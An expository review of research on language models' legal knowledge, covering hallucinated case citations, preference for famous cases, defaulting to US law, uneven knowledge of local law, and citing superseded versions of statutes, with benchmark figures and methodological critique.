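The most detailed study of legal knowledge, *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024), tested models that are now about three years old. It put more than 800,000 queries about US federal cases to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. The sample consisted of 5,000 cases each from the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals and the district courts, spread across years and regions.

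Their 14 tasks gave the model a case and asked about it:

- **Basic records:** whether the case exists, which court decided it, its citation, and who wrote the majority opinion.
- **Content and status:** whether the court affirmed or reversed, a quotation, a case that the opinion cites, and the year in which a later court overruled it.
- **Legal substance:** whether it agrees with another case, its facts, its procedural posture, its later history, the core legal question, and the central holding.

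The researchers checked answers on nine tasks against existing records and found error rates from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. For the other five tasks, which had no such records, they used only 100 cases per court level, asked each question twice and counted contradictions. This gives a minimum error rate, because a model can repeat the same mistake. They call any answer that misstates the facts a "hallucination", so the term covers much more than made-up citations.

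#### Famous cases and higher courts

Dahl and colleagues measured prominence with PageRank, which gives a case a high score when other heavily cited cases cite it. Among Supreme Court cases, error fell as prominence rose. For GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, it fell sharply above the 90th percentile, so these models knew the top tenth of cases much better than the rest. Llama 2's error did not fall sharply there.

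Errors were lowest for the Supreme Court and highest for the district courts, partly because the questions had different numbers of possible answers. The citation in each question reveals the level of the court, which leaves one possible court for a Supreme Court case, 13 for an appeals case and 94 for a district court case. All four models almost always named the Supreme Court correctly, but they named the wrong district court more than 80% of the time.

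The pattern also reversed on one task. After seeing example answers, GPT-4 gave a wrong citation for 69% of Supreme Court cases but only 27% of district court cases. The study did not count refusals to answer as errors, which may explain some of the reversal.

Among the courts of appeals, the models did best on the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, and also did well on the Second and Third, which include New York and Pennsylvania. They did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally consider the most influential. A court's influence may be a poor predictor of how much text it generates, because the Ninth Circuit handles more cases than any other federal appeals court.

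Errors also varied with a case's age. The models made the most errors on the Supreme Court's oldest and newest cases, and the fewest on those from 1953 to 1969. New cases have had little time to accumulate commentary, so a model may be more accurate about an established precedent than about the decision that replaced it.

#### Knowing a case and choosing it

When the models could not identify who had written a Supreme Court opinion, they tended to name a few justices too often. Llama 2 overused the name of Justice Story, who wrote the *Amistad* opinion, and PaLM 2 overused that of Justice McLean, who is best known for dissents. This is the study's clearest sign of a model falling back on certain names. But the overused names differed between models, and McLean is far from the most famous justice, so fame alone does not predict which name a model will overuse.

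The prominence results measure what models know about a given case. A lawyer usually works in the other direction, starting with a dispute and looking for a case that governs it. A model could know famous cases far better than obscure ones and still choose well among the cases it knows.

In the task closest to choosing an authority, models had to name any case that a given opinion cites. Every model was wrong at least 82% of the time at every court level. But the researchers accepted any case the opinion mentioned, even one the court rejected, so a correct answer could be irrelevant to a new dispute.

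### Which cases models cite in a draft

More recent work has let models choose which cases to cite. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, each of which had at some point been the default for free users. The prompts asked for legal documents like those in which courts had found invented cases. The models produced more than 8,000 citations, and the researchers looked up each one to find which were hallucinated.

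GPT-3.5 cited mostly landmark cases, with a median citation count of over 500. Among GPT-4o releases, the lowest median was 105. The share of hallucinated citations fell from about 25% for GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for GPT-4o models from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

The fall in the median from over 500 to 105 is evidence that language models do not all favour famous cases to the same degree. If they did, the medians should have been similar, because all the models received the same prompts and the same law applied. The difference also suggests that GPT-3.5 did not cite famous cases simply because the documents needed them.

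The main complication is that newer models cite more cases per document. Suppose two models cite the same five landmark cases first, and one then adds ten lesser-known cases. The median case on the longer list is less well known, although both models favor landmarks when they can cite only a few cases. A tester could check whether list length explains the difference by comparing only the first case each model cites for each legal point.

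A lower median also does not mean that the cases apply, because the researchers checked only names and references in this experiment and counted a real but irrelevant case as correct. The figures do not establish a steady trend either, since the lowest median belongs to a GPT-4o release, not the newest model. In the blog post *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson limit their conclusion about stalled progress to free and low-cost models. GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025, and OpenAI has released several stronger models since.

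Gaps in what GPT-3.5 learned explain its results at least as well as a bias toward citing well-known cases. A model that had learned only landmark cases would cite those, then make up others when it ran out. GPT-4o's wider range and lower error rate are what we would expect if it had learned more cases. The later rise to 6.57% needs a different explanation. Longer lists may be part of it, because each added case is likely to be one the model learned less well.

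### Recalling a court's citations from memory

Language models still have great difficulty citing particular cases closed-book. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 models on 23,646 items built from 1,000 recent US court opinions. In one task, the model read a research question based on an opinion and had to list the authorities the court had cited. In another, it received some of those citations and had to supply the rest.

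The researchers scored the lists with F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's citations that are right) with recall (the share of the court's citations that the model found). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best scores on both tasks, with 6.80 out of 100 on the first and 6.35 on the second. A model would get a similar score, 6.7, if it listed 10 cases and one of them was among the 20 that the court cited, which is a precision of 10% and a recall of 5%.

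The answer key contains only the authorities the court cited, so a real and suitable alternative counts as wrong. These scores therefore do not mean that 93% of the citations were invented or irrelevant. Human lawyers would lose points too, since about half of the cases courts cited in Kirschenfeld and Chew's study had not appeared in a party's brief. The test also generally limited answers to 400 tokens, which is too short for a long list of full citations.

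When a model scored 40 or lower on a task that required it to name an authority, it usually gave a specific case or citation rather than admit that it did not know one. This happened in more than 94% of low-scoring answers for 20 of the 21 models, and in 89% for GPT-5 mini. Chen and colleagues also told models to abstain when unsure. This prevented some confident wrong answers but did not produce more correct citations, as one would expect if the models lacked the information.

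Yet some models that listed citations poorly could still identify a case from its distinctive facts. GPT-5 mini scored only 1.81 on listing a court's citations but 74 on identifying the source case from an anonymised description. The scores do not separate wrong answers that named famous cases from those that named obscure ones, so they cannot show whether the models defaulted to common cases.

### Highly cited papers and the choice of baseline

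When models give academic references, they tend to name heavily cited papers. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, and checked the 69,557 they gave in three scholarly databases. Depending on the model, the median verified paper had been cited 359 to 1,132 times. The medians for the four fields as a whole are between 50 and 100, so the median verified paper was cited roughly 4 to 23 times as often.

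That comparison is not a fair test of bias. The prompts specified "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" works, so a good answer should contain highly cited papers. Papers also gain citations as they age, and the verified references were almost 12 years old on average. A fairer baseline would be the papers experts list when given the same prompts, or the references in human-written reviews of the same topics.

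The verification step probably raises the medians further, because only references that matched a real paper entered the calculation. If a model cites an obscure paper but gets the title wrong, that paper is excluded. Naser classified about 58% of the unverified references as probably real papers that narrowly missed the threshold for a match. Famous papers are less likely to be excluded this way, since their titles appear more often in training data.

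Some preference for famous papers may well remain after these corrections. *Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2026) describes experiments by Algaba and colleagues in which models writing reference lists strongly favoured highly cited papers, but also recent work, shorter titles and prestigious journals. As with court decisions, citation counts alone cannot separate these preferences.

The legal and academic studies also differ on whether models that cite more famous sources invent fewer citations. In the legal study, GPT-3.5 cited landmark cases and invented about a quarter of its citations, while later models cited less famous cases and invented fewer citations. In Naser's audit of academic references, GPT-5 mini had the lowest rate of unverified references (11.4%), and its verified papers had a median of 1,036 citations. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate (56.8%) and a median of 362. A model can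 avoid inventing sources by learning more of them or by keeping to famous ones, so a low rate of invented citations does not show that it chooses sources for their relevance.

Agreement between models also doesn't establish that a paper is the right one to cite, because the papers that several models are most likely to have learned are the famous ones. Agreement is better evidence that a paper exists. When three or more models gave the same title in reply to a prompt, it matched a real paper 95.6% of the time, compared with 16.5% for titles that only one model gave.

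## Citing the law of the wrong country

Which unemployment insurance law applies depends on where a person lives. If a user doesn't say where they live and the model answers with US rules, it has assumed a country, and the answer is wrong for a user in Germany. A user who does name a place can still get a wrong answer if the model doesn't know that place's law well. Asking where the user lives prevents a wrong assumption, but it doesn't help if the model never learned the local law.

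### Which country a model assumes

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, wrote 60 short prompts on public rules and services, such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms", and removed anything that pointed to a country. They gave the prompts to seven models, four from US developers and three from Chinese ones, in English and in Chinese. They ran each prompt without a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the user's message), with one that asked for a helpful and direct answer, and with one that demanded a single answer. A bilingual annotator labelled all 2,520 answers by the country whose rules they mainly used.

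The table shows percentages of answers, pooled across the seven models. "No single country" means that the answer compared several countries or discussed only general principles.

| Language | System prompt | US rules | Chinese rules | Another country's rules | No single country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | None | 23.6 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 71.7 |
| English | Helpful | 25.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 73.3 |
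| English | Single answer | 74.5 | 0.7 | 16.0 | 8.8 |
| Chinese | None | 1.0 | 51.0 | 0.2 | 47.9 |
| Chinese | Helpful | 1.4 | 45.2 | 0.2 | 53.1 |
| Chinese | Single answer | 2.4 | 53.3 | 1.0 | 43.3 |

The 74.5% figure shows which country's rules models choose when they must give a single answer. Without that requirement, only about a quarter of English answers relied on US rules. In Chinese, the requirement hardly changed the overall share of answers relying on Chinese rules, because it raised the share from 43% to 59% among US-developed models but lowered it from 62% to 46% among Chinese-developed ones.

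A second bilingual coder independently labelled 150 of the answers and agreed with the first on 125. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement. The labels are therefore fairly reliable, but they record only which country an answer assumed, not whether it described that country's law correctly.

The prompts are also shorter than most real questions, which often contain clues to the country, such as a currency or the name of an agency. The Chinese prompts may contain more clues than the researchers intended. They use simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong, and the prompt on administrative appeals includes the mainland's name for the procedure. Some of the answers based on Chinese rules may therefore reflect a sensible reading of the question.

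### Commonness given the language of the question

Llama-3.1-8B used US rules in 49% of its English answers but only 2% of its Chinese ones. If models simply used whichever country's law was most common in their training text, it would have used US rules in both languages, because only about 8% of Llama 3's pretraining text was in languages other than English. Wang and Suresh ran the model on their own machines, so hidden instructions from a provider cannot explain the difference.

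The developer's home country mattered much less than the language. US-developed models used US rules in under 1% of their Chinese answers, and Chinese-developed models used Chinese rules in about 3% of their English answers.

In the formula for prior odds and evidence, the prior for each country therefore depends on how common its law is in text that resembles the question, not in all text. This means the prior already depends on the question's language. A model that works this way responds to the prompt, but partly to its language, which doesn't determine which country's law applies. For example, an international student in Boston who asks in Chinese about overtime pay still needs US law.

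Training text is only one possible cause. Wang and Suresh note that their design cannot separate its effect from the effects of later training on human feedback or of differences between the translated prompts.

### US answers in other languages

*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) reports that models default to US answers even when asked in other languages. The researchers asked 32 models 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as "What is the legal drinking age?", in 12 languages. Human annotators supplied the correct answers for 49 combinations of language and country. In languages other than English, the US answer appeared in 50% of outputs on average. The researchers expected 26%, because countries often share an answer. The drinking age, for example, is 21 in both Indonesia and the United States.

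This seems to conflict with the 1% to 2% of Chinese answers that used US rules in Wang and Suresh's study, but the two studies counted US answers differently. Mor-Lan and colleagues counted a US answer even when it was one item in a list, whereas Wang and Suresh classified such lists as covering several countries. In 17.5% of responses, the model gave a correct local answer and added the US one unprompted. It replaced the local answer with the US one in only 6.5%. In another 8.7%, it preferred an answer that is right in the United States and in some of the countries that use the language. For example, a model answered a Spanish-language question about the emergency number with 911, which works in Mexico but is not Spain's number.

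The excess of US answers was only 5 percentage points for the three questions the researchers classed as law, compared with 30 points for questions about "state and country". This is only weak evidence that legal questions are less affected, because two of the three are yes-or-no questions, on which countries often agree by chance. The "state and country" group also includes legal rules, such as the drinking age and parental leave.

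Training models to follow instructions seems to strengthen their US default. When Mor-Lan and colleagues compared models before and after this training, the trained versions gave more US answers in every model family. They also listed more answers per question, and the two increases were closely correlated (0.95). When a model lists several countries to make its answer more helpful, it tends to include the United States, so pretraining exposure alone probably doesn't explain the default.

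Among countries that share a language, models favoured those with more speakers. In English, they over-represented the United States and under-represented Australia, New Zealand and South Africa. In Spanish, they under-represented Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. The correlation between a country's representation and the logarithm of its speaking population was 0.64, which leaves more than half of the variation unexplained.

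The researchers' neutral baseline gives every country equal weight. But when a question doesn't name a country, favouring large countries is not in itself a mistake, even if people in small countries more often get an answer that doesn't apply to them.

### When a default is reasonable and when to ask

The language of a question carries some information about the country. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) collected exam questions from 86 countries in 91 languages and translated them into English. Some had answers that depend on the country, such as speed limits and voting ages. Translation lowered accuracy on these questions by 4.6 points for GPT-5.5, 8.0 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 8.2 for Claude Opus 4.7. It lowered accuracy on questions with the same answer everywhere by 2.7, 5.6 and 1.0 points, respectively.

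The difference, about 2 to 7 points, is a rough estimate of how much the models lost when the original language no longer hinted at the country. But the questions came from local exams, so their original language always matched the place. Immigrants often ask in a language that doesn't match the country they live in, and even a matching language can be used in many countries.

Defaulting to one country's law is reasonable when the rule varies little between the likely countries, or when a mistake would do little harm and the answer includes the assumed country. A filing deadline meets neither condition. Taranukhin and Shwartz give the example of a tenant whose landlord won't repair the heating. They mark "You generally have 30 days" as a failure because it gives a universal deadline without a place, statute or forum. They also mark a flat refusal to give legal advice as a failure. An acceptable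 answer explains that the deadline depends on the jurisdiction, the lease, the date of notice and the forum, so the tenant knows what information to supply.

Wang and Suresh recommend that a model ask for the user's location or briefly compare countries. If it answers for one country, it should say so first. They also warn that frequent questions can burden newcomers who don't yet know the local terms. But asking "Which country or state are you in?" is a small burden compared with missing a deadline.

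Models often fill in missing facts instead of requesting them from the user. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which models did this silently 41.1% of the time, though the prompts were not specifically about jurisdiction.

*WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) turns the advice about stating scope into a scoring rule and applies it to answers to real users' questions. An answer fails if the question gives no sign of a country and the answer presents US agencies, dollar amounts or laws as though they applied everywhere. It passes if it prominently says the information is specific to the United States or tells the user to check local rules. The table gives the percentage of answers that failed, with and without web search.

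| Model | Factual questions, no search | Factual questions, search | Analytical questions, no search | Analytical questions, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.9 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 10.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.2 | 9.1 | 13.4 | 9.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.6 | 21.0 | 9.5 | 20.6 |

Web search roughly doubled Claude's failure rate and also raised GPT-5.4's, possibly because queries that don't name a country return mostly American pages, which the model then summarises. Search can't reliably correct a wrong assumption about the country if the query contains the same assumption.

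These rates are lower than the share of US answers in Wang and Suresh's study partly because many of the questions are about subjects such as nutrition or relationships and raise no legal issue. The scores are also rough, because another language model did the grading and matched human labels on 83% of only 31 test answers for this rule. The two human annotators reached a kappa of only 0.40 after discussing their disagreements. The doubling for Claude is large enough to take seriously, but differences of a few points are not.

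### How well models know the law of a named place

If the user names the place, the model doesn't have to guess it, but models know some places' law much better than others'. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) took 100 legal problems from Reddit posts about housing, employment, family matters, and crime and traffic, and removed the clues to location. They then asked models about each problem as if it had arisen in Los Angeles, in London and in Sydney. They chose these cities because people there face similar problems under different laws.

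The study tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro in late 2024. Each model had to answer each question, cite a specific provision and summarise it. Two lawyers compared the summaries with the actual provisions and labelled 900 answers. On the sample both labelled, their agreement had a kappa of 0.66.

Minor errors left most of the summary's main points correct. For example, one answer correctly said that a Californian landlord has 21 days to return a deposit, but cited the wrong subsection. In one major error, an answer for Sydney cited a real provision as authority for arresting a defendant who misses court, but the provision deals with offenders' applications to the Supreme Court after a parole or similar order is revoked.

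| City | Any error | Major error | Any error, excluding "no law applies" replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% | 50% |
| London | 55% | 37% | 61% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% | 68% |

The last column matters because when a model replied that no written law applied, Curran and colleagues counted the reply in the total but not as an error. Gemini gave 75 of these 86 replies. Excluding them raises the error rates but doesn't change the order of the cities.

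Only 0.5% of the answers named a law that doesn't exist, so checking for invented laws would have caught almost none of these errors. The study mainly measures whether a provision supports what the model wrote about it, so an accurate summary of a provision that didn't apply to the problem could still have counted as correct.

#### Does the size of a place explain the difference?

Curran and colleagues suggest that models know Californian law better because more people live there and more text discusses it. Their Australian results fit this idea. Answers citing the Fair Work Act, which applies across Australia, had an error rate of 39%. All 32 answers citing the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales, a single state, contained errors.

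But the two acts also cover different subjects, and housing questions had the highest error rate in Los Angeles and London too. Population also doesn't explain why London did worse than Los Angeles, since England and Wales together have more people than California. How each place organises its law may matter. The models cited only 37 different laws for Los Angeles, where a few large codes cover most problems, compared with 78 for London and 62 for Sydney.

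Models also don't always do better on the laws of more populous US states. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025) tested models on state labour law. Without retrieved documents, they scored 0.59 out of 1 on Mississippi's law and 0.32 on Louisiana's, although Louisiana has more people. Population is a poor substitute for counting how often the training text discusses a particular law.

#### Repeated answers

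Curran and colleagues asked each question ten times and kept the most frequent answer. Answers that a model repeated word for word more often were less likely to contain an error. The correlation between the level of repetition and the error rate at that level was −0.89, and −0.94 for major errors. It was weaker for GPT-4o alone, at −0.60.

These correlations compare the average error rates of groups of answers, so they make repetition look more informative about a single answer than it is. Low repetition is a useful warning sign, but a model that consistently makes a wrong assumption, such as that US law applies, may give the same answer ten times.

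### Attaching a rule to the wrong place

A model can reproduce the rules of several places and still attribute a rule to the wrong place. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that applies Chinese, Californian and German law to the same facts. The strongest models scored near the maximum when they compared the three legal systems, but often failed to match individual conclusions to the right system.

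Feng (2026), in *Right Number, Wrong State?*, tested newer models for this kind of confusion. Medicaid, the US health programme for people with low incomes, has different income limits in each state. Feng asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for three limits in every state and the District of Columbia, asking each of the 153 questions twice. The models had no search tools and used little or no reasoning. They gave the right limit in 48% to 68% of answers for pregnant women and infants, but in only 21% to 28% for parents.

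GPT-5.6 Sol gave another state's current limit both times on 25 questions, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 10. For instance, Claude answered a question about Indiana with 218% of the federal poverty level, which is Kentucky's limit. Some matches may be coincidences, because the 51 places share only 30 to 36 different values for each limit. Feng also tested whether limits that a model gave correctly for one state tended to appear as its wrong answers for others, and found no significant effect. The test used only 35 states with unique values, so it may have been too small to detect an effect.

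With a simpler count, far more answers would have appeared to come from other states, 47 of GPT's and 37 of Claude's. Many of those numbers were the right state's limits from earlier years. Claude's answer of 41% for parents in Oklahoma matches Iowa's current limit, but it was also Oklahoma's limit in 2018. For the parents' limit, 12 of Claude's repeated answers and 13 of GPT's were outdated values from the right state, while only 3 and 4 were current values from another state.

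## Citing the wrong version of a law

Many of the wrong Medicaid limits in Feng's test had once been correct for the same state. A model can also make the opposite mistake and apply today's rule to events that an older law governs. In a large study of Chinese civil cases, this mistake accounted for most of the errors, even though the models did well on separate questions about the older law and about when it applies.

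### When an old law still governs

Courts generally apply the law that was in force when the relevant events happened, a principle called non-retroactivity. China's Civil Code, for example, took effect on 1 January 2021 and replaced nine statutes, including the Contract Law. Suppose two companies signed a five-year supply contract in 2019 and a court hears their dispute in 2023. The old Contract Law governs a delivery the supplier missed in 2020, but the Code governs one missed in 2022, because the companies were still performing the contract after the Code took effect. The Supreme People's Court issued the transition rules in December 2020, and Conventus Law (2021), an online legal publication, summarises them.

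*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes exceptions to the rules. A court can apply the Code to earlier events if that better protects people's lawful rights, or if the Code added a provision on a point the old law didn't cover. A court can also decide a case under the old law and use the Code's more specific provisions to explain its reasoning.

Old court decisions often cite text that has since changed. In *NitiBench+*, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) checked the citations in 156,650 Thai decisions against the law in force in September 2026. About 51% of the decisions, and 67% of those from the Supreme Court, cited law that had since been amended or repealed. Anyone who copies a section number from such a decision into a new case may cite a different rule.

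### Chinese cases before and after the Civil Code

Huang and colleagues collected 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. In half of them the court had applied the old statutes, and in the other half the Code. The researchers gave models the facts and the plaintiff's claims, left out the court's reasoning, and asked which provisions should apply. The court's own citations served as the answer key. The score for each case is

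score = provisions that the model and the court both cite in the same version ÷ provisions that either of them cites in any version

If the court relied on two old provisions, and the model cites one correctly but gives the Code's version of the other, the score is 1/2. If the model also adds an irrelevant provision, the score falls to 1/3.

Nine models each answered four random samples of 100 old-law and 100 new-law cases. The table gives their average scores with reasoning switched on, mostly at the highest setting. The last column gives their old-law scores after a short reminder to consider dates.

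| Model | New law governs | Old law governs | Old law governs, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.843 | 0.135 | 0.474 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.820 | 0.014 | 0.113 |
| LegalOne-8B | 0.800 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| Qwen3-80B | 0.798 | 0.028 | 0.386 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.787 | 0.080 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.765 | 0.020 | 0.350 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.746 | 0.092 | 0.394 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.730 | 0.148 | 0.330 |
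| GPT-5.4 | 0.701 | 0.237 | 0.416 |

Without the reminder, every model scored above 0.70 when the new law governed and below 0.25 when the old law did. The researchers also classified the errors, giving each case equal weight regardless of how many provisions it involved. Applying the Code to an old-law case made up 69% to 94% of errors, depending on the model, while applying the old law to a Code case made up at most 14%. Answers that cited both versions also counted as errors, so some of these mistakes may have been attempts to cover both possibilities.

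The gap is smaller in some newer models but has not closed. Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 0.28 and 0.32 on old-law cases and between 0.67 and 0.72 on new-law cases, depending on how much reasoning it used. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.124 on old-law cases and 0.788 on new-law cases. At a medium reasoning setting, it reached its best old-law score, 0.410, and scored 0.682 on new-law cases. Reasoning raised this model's old-law score more than it lowered its new-law score, but part of the change may just be a weaker preference for the Code.

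### Knowing the law and using it

Huang and colleagues used two sets of multiple-choice questions to test whether the models make these errors because they never learned the old statutes. The first set had 50 questions, each asking whether a quoted provision came from the Code or an older statute. The nine models got 88% to 100% right, compared with 50% for guessing. The second set had 16 questions on the rules for which law covers which period, such as which law governs a dispute over events before 2021 when no exception applies. All nine models scored above 80%.

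This study separates knowing the law from using it more clearly than any other covered so far. Dahl and colleagues found that models knew famous court decisions better than obscure ones, so a model that failed to cite an obscure case might never have learned it. Here, the models recognised the old provisions and knew when they applied, but usually cited the new ones.

However, the researchers gave only two options and chose provisions with major changes, which are easier to tell apart. Recalling a provision is harder than recognising it, and *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the difference can be. It tested eight models on nine tasks about time in Chinese law, from putting the events of a case in order to deciding whether a claim is too late. Gemini 3 Flash had the best overall score, 84.57%. It was right 92.92% of the time when asked whether a given version of a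 statute was in force on a given date, but only 60.62% of the time when it had to name the version in force. No other model did better at naming the version.

On average, 85.20% of the errors on that naming task had the right statute but the wrong version label, such as the year of an amendment. More reasoning helped some models, raising LegalOne-8B's accuracy from 24.56% to 47.12%, but wrong labels remained the main type of mistake. With more reasoning, GPT-5.4 omitted the label in 30.32% of its label errors, down from 59.52%, but added a label to a law that should have had none in 18.70%, up from 8.33%. Its accuracy on the task fell slightly, from 59.96% to 58.63%. Poor recall of amendment labels explains less of the Chinese Civil Code result. The old statutes have their own names, so a model needs to know that the Contract Law governs but usually doesn't need to name one of its amendments.

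#### A reminder that named no law

The reminder in the table's last column instructed models to pay attention to the timing of events, the temporal effect of the law and retroactivity. It did not specify which version to choose or supply any legal text, but Qwen3-80B's score still rose from 0.028 to 0.386 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 0.135 to 0.474. The old provisions they cited must have come from their training, so missing knowledge cannot explain all of their earlier errors. Claude Opus 4.6 gained much less, reaching 0.113.

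The reminder did little for models that answered without reasoning first. DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 0.013 to 0.028, and Qwen3-235B stayed at 0.035. Qwen3-30B, answering directly, had the highest old-law score of the nine models without a reminder, 0.292, but fell to 0.264 with one. A stronger reminder that also explained non-retroactivity and its exceptions raised Qwen3-80B, with reasoning on, to 0.512 but Claude Opus 4.6 only to 0.156.

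Huang and colleagues conclude that the models can choose the right version but don't do so by default. Scores on general reasoning tests hardly predicted old-law scores without a reminder, which supports this view. The correlation between old-law scores and scores on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, was 0.189 without a reminder and 0.697 with the short reminder, though this compares only ten model settings.

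But the researchers tried the reminders only on old-law cases. In the formula for prior odds and evidence, a reminder could increase b, the weight a model gives to the dates. It could also shift the prior towards old law whatever the dates are, since people usually mention retroactivity when an older law might matter. Either change would raise scores on old-law cases, but only the second would make the model cite old law more often in new-law cases, which the Code governs. Testing the same reminders on those cases would show which happened.

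#### Uncertainty about the version

The researchers also measured whether reminders made models less certain while they reasoned about versions. They used entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and zero when it is sure of one:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability of each possible next token. For four models run locally, the study averaged H over the places in the written reasoning that named a law or used terms such as "retroactivity".

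Entropy rose with each reminder in all four models. With the short reminder, Qwen3-30B's entropy rose from 0.315 to 0.425 and its score from 0.020 to 0.371. This could mean that the models re-evaluated a choice they would otherwise have made automatically.

Uncertainty doesn't track accuracy closely, though. With the short reminder, Qwen3-235B's entropy rose only from 0.238 to 0.253, yet its score in this experiment rose from 0.155 to 0.524. The stronger reminder raised its entropy again, to 0.266, but not its score. A reminder also changes what a model writes, and entropy may rise because a sentence about retroactivity has more plausible continuations than one that names the Code. Higher entropy therefore doesn't show that a model compared two versions of the law, or that doing so improved its answer.

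### Does commonness explain the preference for the new code?

Frequency alone does not predict that models would choose the Code so often. The Succession Law dates from 1985 and the Contract Law from 1999, so lawyers and courts had written about them for decades. The Code had been in force for only a few years when developers trained these models. If models cited whichever law had been written about most, they would probably have chosen the old statutes.

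The frequency of each name might still contribute. The nine old statutes each covered part of civil law, while one name now covers almost all of it, so "Civil Code" could appear more often than "Contract Law" even if there is more text about the old law overall. With an open model, researchers could count each name in the training text, as Mozafari and colleagues did for people and places.

The direction of the errors fits recency better than frequency. In *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked models to recite articles of Chinese criminal and procedural law from 13 versions between 2000 and 2025. Accuracy peaked for the 2021 and 2022 versions, which the researchers place near the models' training cutoffs, and was lower for both older and newer ones. Older versions had more time to attract commentary, so accumulated text alone would not produce this peak. But if most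 of the available text is recent, the recent versions may also be the ones that appear most often.

In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025), researchers added made-up publication dates to passages from search results without changing the content. The hundredth result was dated 2025, the one above it 2024, and so on up to 1926 for the top result. When models re-ranked the passages, they moved those with newer dates up, according to a summary in *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026). Because the content was the same, its frequency in training cannot explain the change. However, ranking passages is a different task from recalling a statute.

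The Code's prominence may also explain the errors. It was the first Chinese statute titled a "code", and its adoption received wide publicity. Because it is both newer and more prominent than the laws it replaced, the Chinese cases cannot separate the effects of recency and prominence. Minor amendments to little-known statutes would be a better test, because the new version is hardly more famous than the old one.

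The wording of the question may also matter. The prompt asked, in the present tense, which provisions "should apply", and most people who ask that want current law. The effect of the reminder fits this explanation, since the reminder made clear that dates mattered. The prompt's sample format probably did not cause the preference for the Code, because it used the words "Law of the People's Republic of China", which match the names of the old statutes better than the Code's.

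#### The balance of old and new cases

The researchers deliberately included equal numbers of old-law and new-law cases, so the benchmark doesn't show how often models make this error in practice. Old-law cases, which involve events before 2021, will also become rarer over time. The mix of cases also affects which model scores higher. GPT-5.4 averages 0.469 across the two halves and Claude Opus 4.6 averages 0.417. If only one case in ten involved old law, GPT-5.4 would average about 0.65 and Claude Opus 4.6 about 0.74.

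It is sensible for models to default to current law when a user gives no dates, but the facts in these cases usually included the dates, and the models still chose the Code. The old-law and new-law cases also differed in more than their dates. Paired scenarios that changed only the date of the events, from 2022 to 2019, would measure more directly how much the date affects which law models cite.

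### Errors in both directions in German law

Prior and colleagues built a German benchmark of 312 questions that tests for both kinds of error. They used Gemini 3 Pro to write 697 questions and answers about amended provisions in six statutes, and legal experts rejected more than half of them. Of the remaining questions, 115 depend on amendments made after the tested models' training cutoffs and 197 on a version no longer in force.

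In one question of the first kind, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. The objection is valid because an amendment that took effect that January dropped the requirement for a signed letter. In a question of the second kind, a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver on 3 March 2017 without asking a judge, although one was available. The order was unlawful at the time, but would have been lawful under an amendment made that August.

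The table shows the percentage of answers that received full marks for applying the right version. In the last column, the system searched only the versions in force on the date in the question. The rows on older law cover the 113 questions that depend on a single provision.

| Model and question type | From memory | Web search | Date-filtered search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, law newer than training | 13.9 | 16.5 | 74.8 |
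| Claude Sonnet 3.7, law newer than training | 5.2 | 55.7 | 70.4 |
| GPT-5.2, older law governs | 34.5 | 45.1 | 55.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, older law governs | 15.0 | 62.8 | 73.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, older law governs | 12.4 | 15.0 | 47.8 |

The memory scores are probably too low, because models were instructed to rely only on the legal texts provided, and this setting provided none. They were also instructed to reply that the information was insufficient when it was, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so for 25 of the 113 questions. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, graded the answers, and its scores agreed fairly well with a legal expert's on a sample of 192 answers (a kappa of 0.75).

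A correct conclusion did not reliably show that the model knew the law. Answering from memory, GPT-5.1 reached the right outcome on 40% of the questions about new law, but none of its answers got full marks for reasoning. Many questions had only two possible outcomes, such as lawful or unlawful, so a model could be right by luck.

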